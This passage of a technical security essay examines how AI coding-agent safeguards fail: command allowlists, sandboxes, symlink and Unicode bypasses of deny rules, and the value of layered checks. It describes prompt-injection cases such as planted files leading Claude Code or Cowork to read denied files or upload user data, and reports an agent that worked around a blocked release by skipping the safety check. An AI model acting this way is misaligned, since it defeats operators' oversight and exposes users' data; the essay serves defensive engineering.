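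The researchers assumed that every list works as written, so parsing errors would add to these failures. Their language model may also have overlooked some commands. But they inferred each author's aim from the list itself. If a list forbade one way of deleting files, they assumed its author wanted to prevent all deletion. Some authors may have wanted only to block the command their agent usually picks, in which case their lists didn't fail.

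The 93% approval rate doesn't measure how often people approve something harmful, and most of what a coding agent proposes probably deserves approval. Chen and Lin therefore go too far when they argue that the rate largely turns the ask list into an allowlist.

Completing a denylist has different drawbacks from shortening an allowlist. Someone has to find the 217 commands and repeat the search whenever a new program is added to the computer. Many of these commands also have legitimate uses, so a broad ban would block ordinary work.

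### Running programs without a shell

A more thorough fix is to run commands without a shell. The agent supplies the name of a program and a list of arguments, and the operating system starts that program directly. Nothing in an argument can then begin a second command, because no shell interprets the arguments. Placeholders in database commands work the same way, keeping a customer's surname from changing the command around it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) proposes this fix for every command on OpenClaw's allowlist and argues that a larger denylist wouldn't solve the problem.

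Running commands without a shell doesn't stop an attacker from misusing a program's options. Trail of Bits got three popular agents to run code of its choosing by passing unexpected options to approved programs, and it reports that most such systems already ran commands without a shell. It recommends putting a special marker before any text from outside, because many programs treat that marker as the end of the options. The marker protects only the text after it, so the agent's developers still have to decide which options to allow before it.

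Li combined the two ideas in a defense called ShellPlan. It translates a command into a plan once, checks the plan, and runs that same plan without a shell, so the command is not interpreted again after the check. It also lists the permitted options for 20 common programs. In one experiment, ten language models each worked on nine tasks that contained an attack and ten harmless ones.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | Harmless tasks completed, of 100 | Typical delay per task |
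|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Command check from the agent Roo Code | 56 | 84 | 2 milliseconds |
| A language model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1 millisecond |

Roo Code's text check was a poor trade-off here, since it prevented six attacks but led to nine fewer completed tasks. ShellPlan prevented every attack but led to 19 fewer completed tasks. Under ShellPlan, the six most capable models completed 56 of their 60 harmless tasks, while the other four completed only 18 of 40, so it mainly hinders people who use weaker models. Li designed both the defense and the attacks, and an attacker who studied ShellPlan might get some attacks past it.

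ShellPlan supports only part of the shell's language, which causes much of the inconvenience. Its guarantees also exclude commands that run a project's own code, such as its tests. A coding agent has to run tests to be useful, and the text of the command doesn't reveal what the tests will do.

### Limits enforced by the operating system

An operating-system sandbox can limit what a program does while it runs, however the command is written. Anthropic introduced one for Claude Code in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), a month after the September advisory. According to Anthropic's current documentation, permission rules apply to the text of a command before it runs, while the sandbox applies to the running process and every program it starts.

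By default, a sandboxed command can change files only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the programmer has added, and it can connect only to approved internet addresses. A parsing error like those in the advisories could still let an unwanted program run in the sandbox, but the program couldn't change files outside those folders. It could read most files on the computer, including saved passwords, unless the programmer forbids that, though the limit on connections makes it harder to send the passwords elsewhere.

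Anthropic tested the need for such limits in February 2026, when a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. A classifier had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and connections would have stopped the attack.

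Li's results support this. A read-only sandbox in one of the eight agents prevented lasting changes to files in all 116 cases Li tested with it. But the agent switched the sandbox off when a command matched the user's allow rules, which removed the protection from 39 of the 55 commands with risky options. The user's list of harmless programs had overridden their request for a read-only sandbox.

Claude Code has a documented behavior with some of the same risk. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. In the standard mode, the programmer normally has to confirm the retry, but an allow rule that matches the command also approves it. A programmer who wrote the rule to avoid a prompt may not realize that it can also let the command run outside the sandbox. One setting turns these retries off.

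The sandbox can also fail open. It is off by default, and if it is turned on but can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless configured otherwise. A company that relies on the sandbox should change that setting so that Claude Code won't start without it.

A sandbox can still leak data through the exceptions it allows. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the sandbox had to permit connections to Anthropic's own service. Outside researchers showed that a file with hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's documents through that service to an attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this by inspecting those connections and accepting only those with the session's own credentials.

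Anthropic's documentation lists tools that don't work inside the sandbox, including Docker, which many programmers use to package software, and most programs that connect directly to a database. A programmer can exempt a tool, but it then runs with full access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance for this reason. However, commands inside the sandbox need far less confirmation, and Anthropic measured an 84% drop in prompts. Stricter parsing and shorter allowlists increase the number of prompts.

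### Text rules against accidents

A rule that blocks only one of the hundreds of forms a hostile command can take can still be useful, because much of the harm that agents do involves no attacker. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that misunderstood an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, and others that tried to change a live database. These agents were trying to help and had no reason to disguise their commands.

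A text rule works well against accidents. Anthropic says a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes, and warns that it "isn't a security boundary around the program". The usual form is the one that matters for preventing accidents. The rule takes a minute to write, adds almost no delay when it runs, and blocks a specific action the programmer has already decided against.

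It can also stop actions that a sandbox allows. The deleted branches were on another server, which the agent needed to reach for its normal work. A sandbox that permits the connection can't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. It also doesn't protect files inside the project folder, because the agent needs to edit them.

Chen and Lin found that the commands missing from denylists were generally the less popular ones, which an agent is less likely to pick by accident. But for deletion commands, popularity made almost no difference to whether a command was missing. An agent may also try another method after a refusal. In one of Anthropic's examples, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing software, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

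Anthropic's newer "auto mode" uses a language model to judge a command's likely effect instead of its wording. In testing, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. When it blocks an action, the software instructs Claude to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops and asks the user.

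The garden shop can use a deny rule to block the usual command for deleting orders, and let the judge catch some of the unusual ones. It should also give the agent an account on the live database that can read orders but not delete them, so that the database rejects the deletion however the agent words the command.

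## File links and Unicode text: comparing names in different forms

A deny rule can protect a file as well as block a command, but one file can have several names. Suppose the garden shop forbids Claude Code to read its supplier price list. If the agent requests the list under another name, a check that compares names letter by letter finds no match. The check has to convert both names to one standard form before comparing them, and that form has to agree with how the operating system finds the file. Otherwise the agent can open a different file from the one the check approved.

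### Links to denied files

A *symbolic link* is a small file that contains the path to another file. When a program opens the link, the operating system opens the other file instead. The shop might keep a link called "current catalog" and point it at a new file each spring, so that its programs can use the same name every year.

OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025) reports that Claude Code didn't account for file links when it checked deny rules, so it could still reach a file through a link after a user had forbidden access to it. Four months later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) described almost the same flaw. OSV's *GHSA-66q4-vfjg-2qhh* (2026), from the same day, concerns a command that changes folder before it writes a file.

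| Flaw | Published | What the check missed | Severity (CVSS 4.0) | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59829 | October 2025 | A link to a denied file | 2.3 | 1.0.120 |
| CVE-2026-25724 | February 2026 | A link to a denied file | 2.3 | 2.1.7 |
| CVE-2026-25722 | February 2026 | A change of folder before a write | 7.7 | 2.0.57 |

Version 1.0.120 fixed the first link flaw but still had the second. The public sources don't show whether the first repair was incomplete or the second flaw was in a separate part of the program. MITRE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026), the official record of the second flaw, doesn't refer to the first. Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.7 list a different permission fix and don't mention links. Miggo, a security company, looked for the code change that fixed the first flaw and couldn't find it (*CVE-2025-59829*).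 The second advisory says that Claude Code failed to "strictly enforce" deny rules, which might hint at a partial repair, but that wording is weak evidence.

Terra Security's *When AI Becomes the Attack Surface* describes the second flaw, which the company found. A researcher denied Claude Code access to a file, then created a link to it with the harmless name "test.py". Claude Code read the file through the link. This does little damage when the user made the link, but Terra Security is concerned about a hostile project that contains such a link and comments that lead the agent to inspect it.

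The vulnerability works partly through meaning, but it also depends on a flaw in ordinary code, so the company is only half right to contrast it with exploits that target such flaws. Misleading comments can persuade a model to open a file, but the deny rule was supposed to block the read even then, and it failed because of the code flaw. Anthropic fixed the flaw quickly. Terra Security's *The Industry Is Fixated on AI Finding Vulnerabilities* dates the disclosure to January 1, 2026, and version 2.1.7 came out on January 14.

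GitLab scores the second flaw 7.5 on the older CVSS scale, far above the official 2.3. It rates the loss of confidentiality as large, while the official record lists it as small. GitLab is more convincing on this point, because people write deny rules for the files they most want to protect. But GitLab's score, like the one for Guardrails AI's installer, leaves out the user's part in the attack. Including the user's part lowers the score to 6.5. CISA's entry listed no exploitation on the day the record appeared.

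### Names that depend on the current folder

Many commands name a file without saying where it is, and the shell then looks in the current folder. So "Prices.txt" can be one file in the shop's project folder and another in its archive. CVE-2026-25722 arose because Claude Code didn't properly validate folder changes combined with writes, so a command could move into a protected folder and then create or change files there without the user's confirmation.

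The advisory names one such folder, `.claude`, where Claude Code keeps settings, including users' saved permission rules. Someone who can write there may be able to weaken later checks, which helps explain why this flaw scores so much higher than the link flaws. As in the shell advisories, a reliable attack required untrusted content in the agent's context window.

Anthropic now documents that when a command changes folder and sends its output to a file, Claude Code asks the user if it can't determine which folder the file would end up in.

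### Converting the rule as well as the request

For links, the current check considers both the path Claude requested and the path the link leads to. A deny rule applies if either path matches, and an allow rule applies only if both do. Suppose the shop allows reading in its project folder and denies reading in the folder with its keys. A link in the project folder that leads to a key fails the allow rule and matches the deny rule, so Claude Code blocks the read.

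Before version 2.1.268, the check resolved links in requested paths but not in deny rules. On a Mac, the folder `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`, so a user's deny rule for `/etc` didn't apply when Claude asked for a file by its `/private/etc` path.

Links can also mislead a person who approves changes. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reports that in July 2026 the security company Wiz showed that a link disguised as an ordinary project file could turn one approval into a write to a sensitive file. The six assistants included Claude Code. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that three of the six vendors had fixed the flaw and that there was no evidence of real attacks. Anthropic's documentation now says that when a link would take a write outside the project, the approval prompt names the destination file.

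Resolving a path that leads to another computer can contact that computer and, on Windows, send it the user's credentials. Claude Code therefore normally asks before its file tools read from such a path. Since version 2.1.292, an allow rule doesn't prevent this prompt.

### When the file changes after the check

Even if a check resolves every link, another program may redirect one of them after the check runs and before the agent opens the file. MITRE's *CWE-367* calls this a time-of-check time-of-use race condition.

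The two deny-rule flaws didn't depend on such timing, because the link could have been in place all along. CVE Find's *CWE-367 Details* repeats MITRE's note that not every link flaw is a race. But coding agents do make races possible, because an agent can start a program and keep reading files while that program runs.

When one of Claude Code's tools opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location. If it does this just before opening the file, the path could still change between the check and the opening. A program can prevent this by opening the file first, using the operating system to identify which file it opened, and reading from that open file only if it passes the check. Another program could still rewrite the contents, so a program that checks the contents should pass along the same copy it checked.

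GCVE's *CWE-367*, which reproduces MITRE's text, gives as its most basic advice not to check before use. This doesn't fix the weakness, but it limits the false sense of security. A guard layer can hardly follow this advice, since its job is to check first. An operating-system sandbox comes closer to following it, because the operating system decides at the moment of access. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, recommends resolving links before any comparison and keeping a sandbox underneath in case the comparison fails.

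Claude Code's sandbox doesn't replace deny rules, though. The University of Vermont notes that the sandbox's file limits don't cover Claude Code's built-in Read tool. Deny rules cover that tool but not a Python script that opens files itself, so the shop needs both the sandbox and deny rules to protect its price list.

The two mechanisms also have to treat links consistently. Before Claude Code 2.1.64, a sandboxed program could create a link to a place outside the project, and Claude Code's main process, which isn't in the sandbox, followed the link when it wrote a file. According to OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026), neither the program nor the main process could have written there alone. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the editing tools refuse to write to a path that is itself a link, and direct Claude to the link's target.

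### Two ways to store "café"

The same problem occurs in text. The Unicode standard assigns a number, called a *code point*, to each character in most of the world's writing systems. A computer can store "café" as four code points, with one for "é", or as five, with a plain "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on screen but match only after normalization.

The Unicode standard defines four normalization forms. NFC combines letters with their accents where a combined character exists, and NFD separates them. After either conversion, the two versions of "café" are identical, with four code points in NFC and five in NFD. Which form a program uses matters less than using the same one for both strings it compares. The other two forms, NFKC and NFKD, also replace characters that Unicode treats as variants of others, so a raised ² becomes an ordinary 2.

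Suppose the shop's denylist contains a rival's name, "Café Fern", with four code points in the first word. If a customer's phone sends that word as five, the filter won't match it unless the gateway first converts the message to NFC. It is easier to overlook the opposite mistake, where the gateway converts every message to NFC but an administrator has pasted the name into the list in the five-code-point form. That entry can never match, so the gateway has to convert the list too. Otherwise the filter fails silently, as LiteLLM's did when the labels differed by one letter.

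### Checking before or after conversion

MITRE's *CWE-180* describes the weakness of checking input before converting it to standard form. In its example, a program accepts only paths that begin with the name of a safe folder. A path can begin with that name and then include an instruction to go up one level, so it passes the check but converts to a location outside the safe folder. MITRE's fix is to convert the path first and then check the result. The entry also lists a matching rule from a Java coding standard, "Normalize strings before validating them".

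A gateway has at least three ways to arrange these steps. Suppose its list is in NFC and the customer's message has the longer "café":

| What the gateway does | Message with the rival's name | Other messages |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the message, then converts it | Gets through | Reach the model converted |
| Converts the message, then checks and forwards the result | Refused | Reach the model converted |
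| Converts a copy and checks that, then forwards the original | Refused | Reach the model as typed |

The last arrangement preserves the customer's wording, but the check and the model again process different versions of the text. The risk is small with NFC, because the two versions are equivalent by definition. It grows with stronger conversions, which may remove meaning that is still present in the original the model receives.

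MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice. Web software often writes special characters as codes, and a code can stand for the character that begins another code. If the gateway decodes a message and checks it, and a later program decodes it again, the second decoding can produce text that no check has inspected. (Applying NFC twice is safe, because the second pass changes nothing.)

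Normalizing a streamed answer piece by piece can also fail. If one piece ends with the "e" of "café" and the next begins with the accent, normalizing each piece separately won't combine them. The check has to join the pieces before normalizing them.

### The tokenizer's reading

A program called a *tokenizer* splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, and a language model works with those numbers rather than with code points. Some tokenizers normalize the text first and others don't, so the two versions of "café" may or may not become the same tokens.

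A guard model and the model it protects often have different tokenizers, so the same string can reach them as two different token sequences, even after the gateway has normalized it. The operating system determines which file a path leads to, and a program checking the path can query it. Tokens have no such shared reference, because each model has learned from its training data what a sequence usually means, and a spelling that is common in one model's data may be rare in the other's.

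In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (2025), Hackett, Birch and colleagues found that changing characters caused six prompt detectors to miss attacks at very different rates. They attributed the variation partly to the tokenizers.

The shop can test its word filter for the simplest of these problems by sending an accented canary word in both forms.

### What strong normalization costs

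Stronger normalization catches more variants, but applying it to all text can change what users wrote. The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text and warns that NFKC and NFKD lose information and are most suitable for restricted uses such as identifiers. If a customer asks whether to add "1½ spoonfuls" of fertilizer, NFKC turns the fraction into a 1, a slash and a 2, so the model receives "11⁄2 spoonfuls". It also turns "10⁵ seeds" into "105 seeds".

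Some filters go beyond these forms and remove accents. In Spanish, "año" means "year" and "ano" means "anus", so a profanity filter that strips accents could block a customer's question about how many years a rose lives. Ignoring capitals causes problems in Turkish, where the dotted and dotless "i" are separate letters, each with its own capital. Deleting invisible characters damages Persian text, which uses one to keep certain letters within a word from joining. It also breaks some emoji, such as the woman at a computer. Emojifyi's *Unicode Normalization Forms* uses that emoji to show that NFC leaves such combinations intact.

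Converting text to a standard form can also alter names. A gateway that strips accents before looking up an account may confuse Müller with Muller. Even NFC replaces some variant characters that people use in Japanese names. Many programming languages treat "Total" and "total" as different variables, so lowercasing code can merge them, and converting text inside quotation marks changes what the program prints.

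For ordinary messages, a sensible compromise is to apply the strong conversion only to a copy, and to follow a match there with a second check instead of an automatic refusal. The customer who wrote "año" then gets an answer after a short delay. The check and the model still receive different texts, so this method should supplement a check on the text that the gateway forwards.

Identifiers can be handled more strictly, provided that the check compares them the same way as the system that will use them. Claude Code ignores capitalization when it compares domain names, which is correct because the domain name system does too. File names have no universal rule. Linux normally treats the two versions of "café" as two files, while macOS treats them as one. A check that normalizes names would therefore confuse two different files on Linux, while a check that doesn't would fail to recognize a protected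 file on macOS when its name is written in the other form.

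## What the cases share, and what each layer adds

A word filter that skips chat messages and a file rule that misses a link are different mistakes, but both leave an operator relying on protection that isn't there. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Cause | Direction of failure | Access needed | Known attacks | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI policy files and packages | Library trusted text that outsiders could write | Attacker reads files or runs code | A victim who loads or installs them | None reported | New versions for files, unclear for packages |
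| Guardrails AI 0.10.1 | Stolen employee token | Attacker runs code | The token | Malicious release | Quarantine, new credentials |
| LiteLLM custom checks | Word filter used as a sandbox | Attacker runs code | Administrator key | Attempts on decoys | RestrictedPython |
| LiteLLM word filter | Mismatched label | Text passes unchecked | Any valid key | None reported | Unclear |
| n8n guard node | Weak separation of rules and text | Check approves forbidden text | A message to the workflow | None reported | Version 2.10.0 |
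| Microsoft and OpenAI defaults | Fail open by design | Text passes unchecked | None, an outage is enough | None reported | Operator's settings or code |
| Cloudflare, 2019 | Backtracking pattern | Service stops | None, an engineer's mistake | None, but a real outage | Linear-time engine, staged releases |
| Red Hat's pattern detector | No limit on running time | Service stops or text passes unchecked | Adjacent network | None reported | Update |
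| Altered prompt templates | Guard model misled by added text | Guard refuses harmless requests | The template | Experiments only | Original template |
| Text that prolongs reasoning | No effective limit on the guard's reasoning | Service slows down | A page the agent reads | Experiments only | Limits, separate capacity |
| Claude Code commands | Parsing errors, broad allowlist | Unapproved commands run | Text the agent reads | None reported | Better parsing, shorter allowlist |
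| Claude Code file rules | Check ignored links | Agent opens denied files | A link to the file | None reported | Links resolved before comparison |

### Defects, choices, experiments and attacks

Most of these cases are defects that a programmer could fix. The defaults at Microsoft and OpenAI are documented choices, so operators won't get a security advisory about changing them. The altered templates and the text that prolongs reasoning have appeared only in experiments.

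Only two rows involve known hostile activity. The malicious release of Guardrails AI harmed an unknown number of people, and the attempts to exploit LiteLLM's test function were recorded only on decoys. Cloudflare's outage, which involved no attacker, did the most measurable damage.

"None reported" is weaker evidence that nobody exploited a flaw when exploiting it leaves few traces. An intruder who runs code on a server tends to leave strange files or connections, but a forbidden message that a filter skipped looks like any other message in the log. People may have got past LiteLLM's word filter many times without anyone noticing.

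The least damaging flaws were often the easiest to exploit. Any customer could get a forbidden word past LiteLLM's filter, while running code on its gateway required an administrator key. Claude Code's command flaws were the worrying exception, because an attacker could run code on a programmer's computer by planting text that the agent would read and follow.

### A study of 295 advisories

A dozen cases chosen because they are instructive can't show which mistakes are typical. Shifat and colleagues, who counted the slow regular expressions in AI-related advisories, also counted every other type of weakness. They searched the advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 for keywords such as "llm", "openai" or "langchain", and found 295 advisories about 133 packages. After reading each package's documentation, they judged 33 of the packages unrelated to language models.

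The 295 advisories list 99 weakness types from MITRE's catalogue. These are the ten most frequent:

| Weakness | What happens | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | Outside text runs as program code | 24 |
| Unsafe deserialization | A program rebuilds stored objects from data it shouldn't trust | 22 |
| Command injection | Outside text changes a command | 22 |
| Operating-system command injection | The same, for commands to the operating system | 19 |
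| Cross-site scripting | Outside text runs in a visitor's browser | 19 |
| Path traversal | A file name leads outside the permitted folder | 18 |
| Inefficient regular expressions | A pattern takes far too long to match | 14 |
| Allocation without limits | A program hands out memory or other resources without a cap | 12 |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption | A request uses up the machine's capacity | 11 |
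| SQL injection | Outside text changes a database command | 11 |

An advisory can list several types, so adding up the column would count some advisories twice.

Shifat and colleagues found no coding weakness specific to language models, and conclude that the patterns resemble those of conventional software. The method favors that result, because people who file advisories choose from an existing catalogue and could easily put a new kind of mistake under an old name. But the individual cases support the conclusion, since a settings field that runs as Python, a slow matching pattern and a link to the wrong file were all familiar problems before chat assistants existed.

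The researchers then drew 100 advisories at random from the 260 that concerned AI packages or software that often supports them. Two of them independently sorted these into ten risk categories published by OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. They placed 44 under supply chain, 20 under excessive agency (giving a model more power than it should have) and 18 under prompt injection. The database lists flaws in packages, and any flawed package is a supply-chain risk to those who install it, which makes the figure of 44 less striking.

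Of the 100 advisories, 37 fell into more than one category. Seven of those combined a hostile prompt, careless handling of the model's output and excessive permissions. The coding mistake is usually an old one, but an attacker can now reach it by writing a prompt that makes the model pass harmful text to a tool. An advisory's weakness type records the mistake but not how the attacker reached it.

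None of this measures how common flaws are in guard layers. The researchers didn't mark which advisories concerned checks, and many of the packages are model servers or agent frameworks. The database omits flaws that nobody has reported, and it covers packages that people install, not a vendor's own servers. It gives no total to compare the flaws with. Ten advisories for one library may mean its programmers are careless or many researchers are examining it. Most of the flaws in the first table became public outside the study's 13 months.

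### What two checks are worth

Vendors and researchers often recommend several layers of checks, a principle called *defense in depth*. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's value is easy to calculate if the checks fail independently, meaning that one check is no more likely to miss a request because another has missed it.

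Suppose each of two checks misses 5% of forbidden requests. If they are independent, the share that both miss is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

That is 0.25%, or 25 requests in 10,000. Now suppose a shared fault disables both checks for 1% of requests, perhaps because the gateway skips a field that both of them need. All of that 1% gets through, along with 0.25% of the other 99%:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025 = 0.012475

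The total is about 1.25%, five times as much as before, and the shared fault accounts for four fifths of it. This affects which improvements are worth making:

| Arrangement | Forbidden requests that get through |
|---|---|
| Two checks, no shared fault | 0.25% |
| Two checks, shared fault on 1% of requests | 1.25% |
| The same, with each check's own misses cut to 2.5% | 1.06% |
| The same as the 1.25% case, with a third check that has the same fault | 1.01% |
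| The same as the 1.25% case, with the shared fault cut to 0.5% | 0.75% |

Halving the shared fault helps more than twice as much as adding a third check, but most operators would find the third check easier to buy.

Reliability engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Their standard measure is the beta factor, which *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) defines as the conditional probability that a common cause disables the other channels too. With the shared fault, each check in the example misses 5.95% of forbidden requests. The shared fault accounts for one percentage point of that, so the beta factor is about 17%.

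Yang also measured how independent real checks are, using 560 actions that a guard layer should stop an AI agent from taking. A set of 174 patterns missed 13.4% of the actions, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. If the two checks were independent, 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% did. But two language models that each missed 10.5% missed the same 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% that independence predicts.

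The result can also be expressed as a number of independent checks. For two checks with the same miss rate, Yang's formula divides the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the single one:

ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3

Two judges therefore give the operator about as much protection as 1.3 checks, while the patterns and the judge together give about as much as two. By the same formula, the pair with the 1% shared fault in the earlier example is equivalent to about 1.55 checks.

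A plausible explanation is that patterns respond to wording and models to meaning, so they miss different things. Some actions are also hard to judge, and any two judges will tend to misjudge those. Yang couldn't separate the two effects, since difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap, depending on the measure. An operator who only wants to know what gets through doesn't need to separate them.

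The near-perfect independence of patterns and judges may not hold elsewhere. The project that wrote the patterns also wrote most of the test actions, and it had added patterns when some of those actions exposed a missing rule. On actions from another source, the patterns missed 52.9%, and adding a judge gave a result about halfway between what full overlap and independence would predict. Also, nobody in the experiment was trying to defeat both checks at once.

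### Where shared faults come from

The clearest common cause is the parser or the code that extracts text for the checks. If that code leaves out the garden shop's photo captions, they will go unchecked even if the shop adds ten more checks.

A shared gateway is another. Someone with a stolen administrator key can switch off every check on it, and a forgotten direct route to the model's provider bypasses them all. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes how the ATLAS experiment at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has one system for running its detector and a separate, redundant one that can independently put the equipment into a safe state. A gateway that routes requests, stores the keys and runs all the checks combines functions that ATLAS keeps separate.

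Guard models can share blind spots even when they come from different companies. In Yang's experiment, all six pairs among four judges tended to miss the same actions, and three of those pairs combined an OpenAI model with one from Anthropic. An operator also may not know which models are running. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one judge and received Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, only the model name recorded with each call revealed the substitution. Such substitutions could make two checks that an operator chose for their differences more alike without anyone noticing.

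Error handlers are easier to overlook because they run only when something fails. Programmers often use the same error handler for every check. If it treats an error as a clean result, as the one in OpenAI's library does by default, one broken network connection can make every check that depends on that connection appear to pass.

The 1% in the example is invented, and operators cannot reliably look up their own figure. Experts can also badly underestimate rare failures. In 2008 an electrical fault at CERN's Large Hadron Collider released helium into the tunnel, and according to Sakharov the flow was well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis.

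### What an extra check costs

A new check adds code that can fail, permissions an attacker can misuse, and packages or services that other people control. In the three rows of the first table where an attacker could run code, software meant to provide protection made this possible.

Another invented example puts numbers on the trade-off. Suppose the garden shop receives 10,000 forbidden requests a year and has the two checks with the 1% shared fault. A third check would stop about 24 more requests. If the shop considers a break-in on its gateway as bad as 10,000 missed requests, the third check is worth adding only if it raises the yearly chance of a break-in by less than about 0.24 percentage points. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, but a filter that compares words and has no access to keys probably adds less risk than that. A function that runs submitted Python next to the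 keys, as LiteLLM's did, could easily add more.

The benefit also depends on what the existing checks already catch. Yang added various checks to groups of three judges and counted the forbidden actions each one stopped that the three judges had missed. Across the four possible groups, with referrals to a human counted as misses, the pattern set stopped 86 and a fourth judge only 22. If referrals count as catches, the figures are 31 and 21, so the patterns' advantage depends partly on whether someone is there to handle referrals.

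An extra package of patterns for cloud services cut the pattern set's own misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it stopped none of the actions that the three judges had missed. A vendor could honestly advertise the package as a 20% improvement, yet installing it alongside those judges would have added code to maintain and no extra protection against these actions. A buyer should therefore test a new check on requests that the current checks miss, not on a general benchmark.

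### Least privilege

*Least privilege* means giving each component only the access it needs. It is the most broadly useful general remedy because it still works when a check returns the wrong verdict. That is the reason to deny custom checks access to the gateway's keys and to give an agent a read-only database account.

Least privilege would have limited the damage in most of the cases where an attacker could run code or commands. It doesn't fix a word filter that never runs, and it wouldn't have kept Cloudflare's pattern from exhausting the processors. If an assistant needs permission to issue refunds, the shop still has to decide which ones to allow.

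### One shared parse

The best remedy for parser differentials is to interpret each request once. The gateway parses the request, passes the fields to the checks, and builds a new request from those same fields to send to the model's provider. Li's ShellPlan does this for shell commands by running the plan it has checked. The provider's software will still parse the new request, but the gateway can write it in a plain form that the two parsers are unlikely to interpret differently.

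This makes the parser a common cause of failure, since every check depends on it. However, if the parser drops the photo captions, neither the checks nor the model sees them, because the gateway forwards only what it has parsed. Customers may complain that the assistant ignores their captions, but no unchecked caption reaches the model. The benefit disappears if the gateway copies fields it doesn't recognize into the new request. If it leaves them out, though, a provider's new features won't work until someone updates the gateway.

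### Breaking checks on purpose

A canary request tests a check that is supposed to be working. To find out what happens when the check fails, an operator can use *fault injection*, which means deliberately breaking something in a copy of the service that no customer uses and watching where the requests go. The garden shop could stop its guard model, delay the guard's reply beyond the time limit, replace the verdict with an empty or badly formatted one, or remove a setting that the gateway needs. For each fault, it would send one harmless and one forbidden question and record whether each one reached the model.

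The code that combines the verdicts is often small enough to test completely. With five checks that each end in allow, block or no verdict, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and a program can try them all almost instantly. A gateway that fails closed should forward the request only when all five checks return "allow". These tests cover the decision but not whether every route reaches the code that makes it, so the shop still needs canaries.

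GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* includes the kind of flaw such tests find. AIIR, a tool that checks signed receipts, had one automated check that could report success whatever the result, and another path that skipped signature verification for some kinds of input. The maintainers found these problems in an internal review, while looking for ways to defeat their own software. In version 1.7.0 they made every affected path fail closed and added a test for each.

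A test with a valid configuration could not have found the Auth.js flaw, in which an error message was treated as a sign-in record. The advisory suggests checking the log before a new version goes live and treating any configuration error as a failed health check. The same check would suit an AI gateway.

Many automated testing tools look for crashes, but most flaws that let text through don't cause any. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such flaws logic bugs, meaning the software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. Writing down a guard layer's implicit rule, such as "no request reaches the model unless every required check has allowed it", lets both people and programs look for exceptions.

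### Proofs about small components

Tests can show that a flaw exists, but they can rule flaws out only if they cover every possible case. *Formal verification* covers every case with a mathematical proof, which used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

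Fuzz tests run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find ones that crash it. For 239 existing fuzz tests, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proof checker Rocq confirmed each proof, and the work took a few weeks.

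OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says a typical proof is about 600,000 lines long for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. It also says Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a widely used XML parser.

The proofs cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, so they don't apply to a gateway that uses several threads or runs on another kind of processor. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that the proofs also depend on mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, which themselves need checking. Keles suggests naming the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

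That advice matters for parsers. Suppose a request contains the field "question" twice, and the gateway's parser keeps the first one while the provider's parser keeps the last. The check then inspects one question and the model answers the other. The parsers could both have valid proofs of memory safety, because neither crashes or accesses memory that it shouldn't. Memory safety is a property of a single program, so showing that two parsers agree requires a separate proof.

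A no-crash proof wouldn't have stopped Guardrails AI's policy files from leaking private files either, because the XML feature responsible worked correctly.

Another result from Anthropic's project is closer to what a guard layer needs. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the format's written standard. Two parsers proven to follow the same standard must agree if it allows only one result for each input. If the standard leaves a case open, as it might for the repeated field, both parsers can follow it and still disagree.

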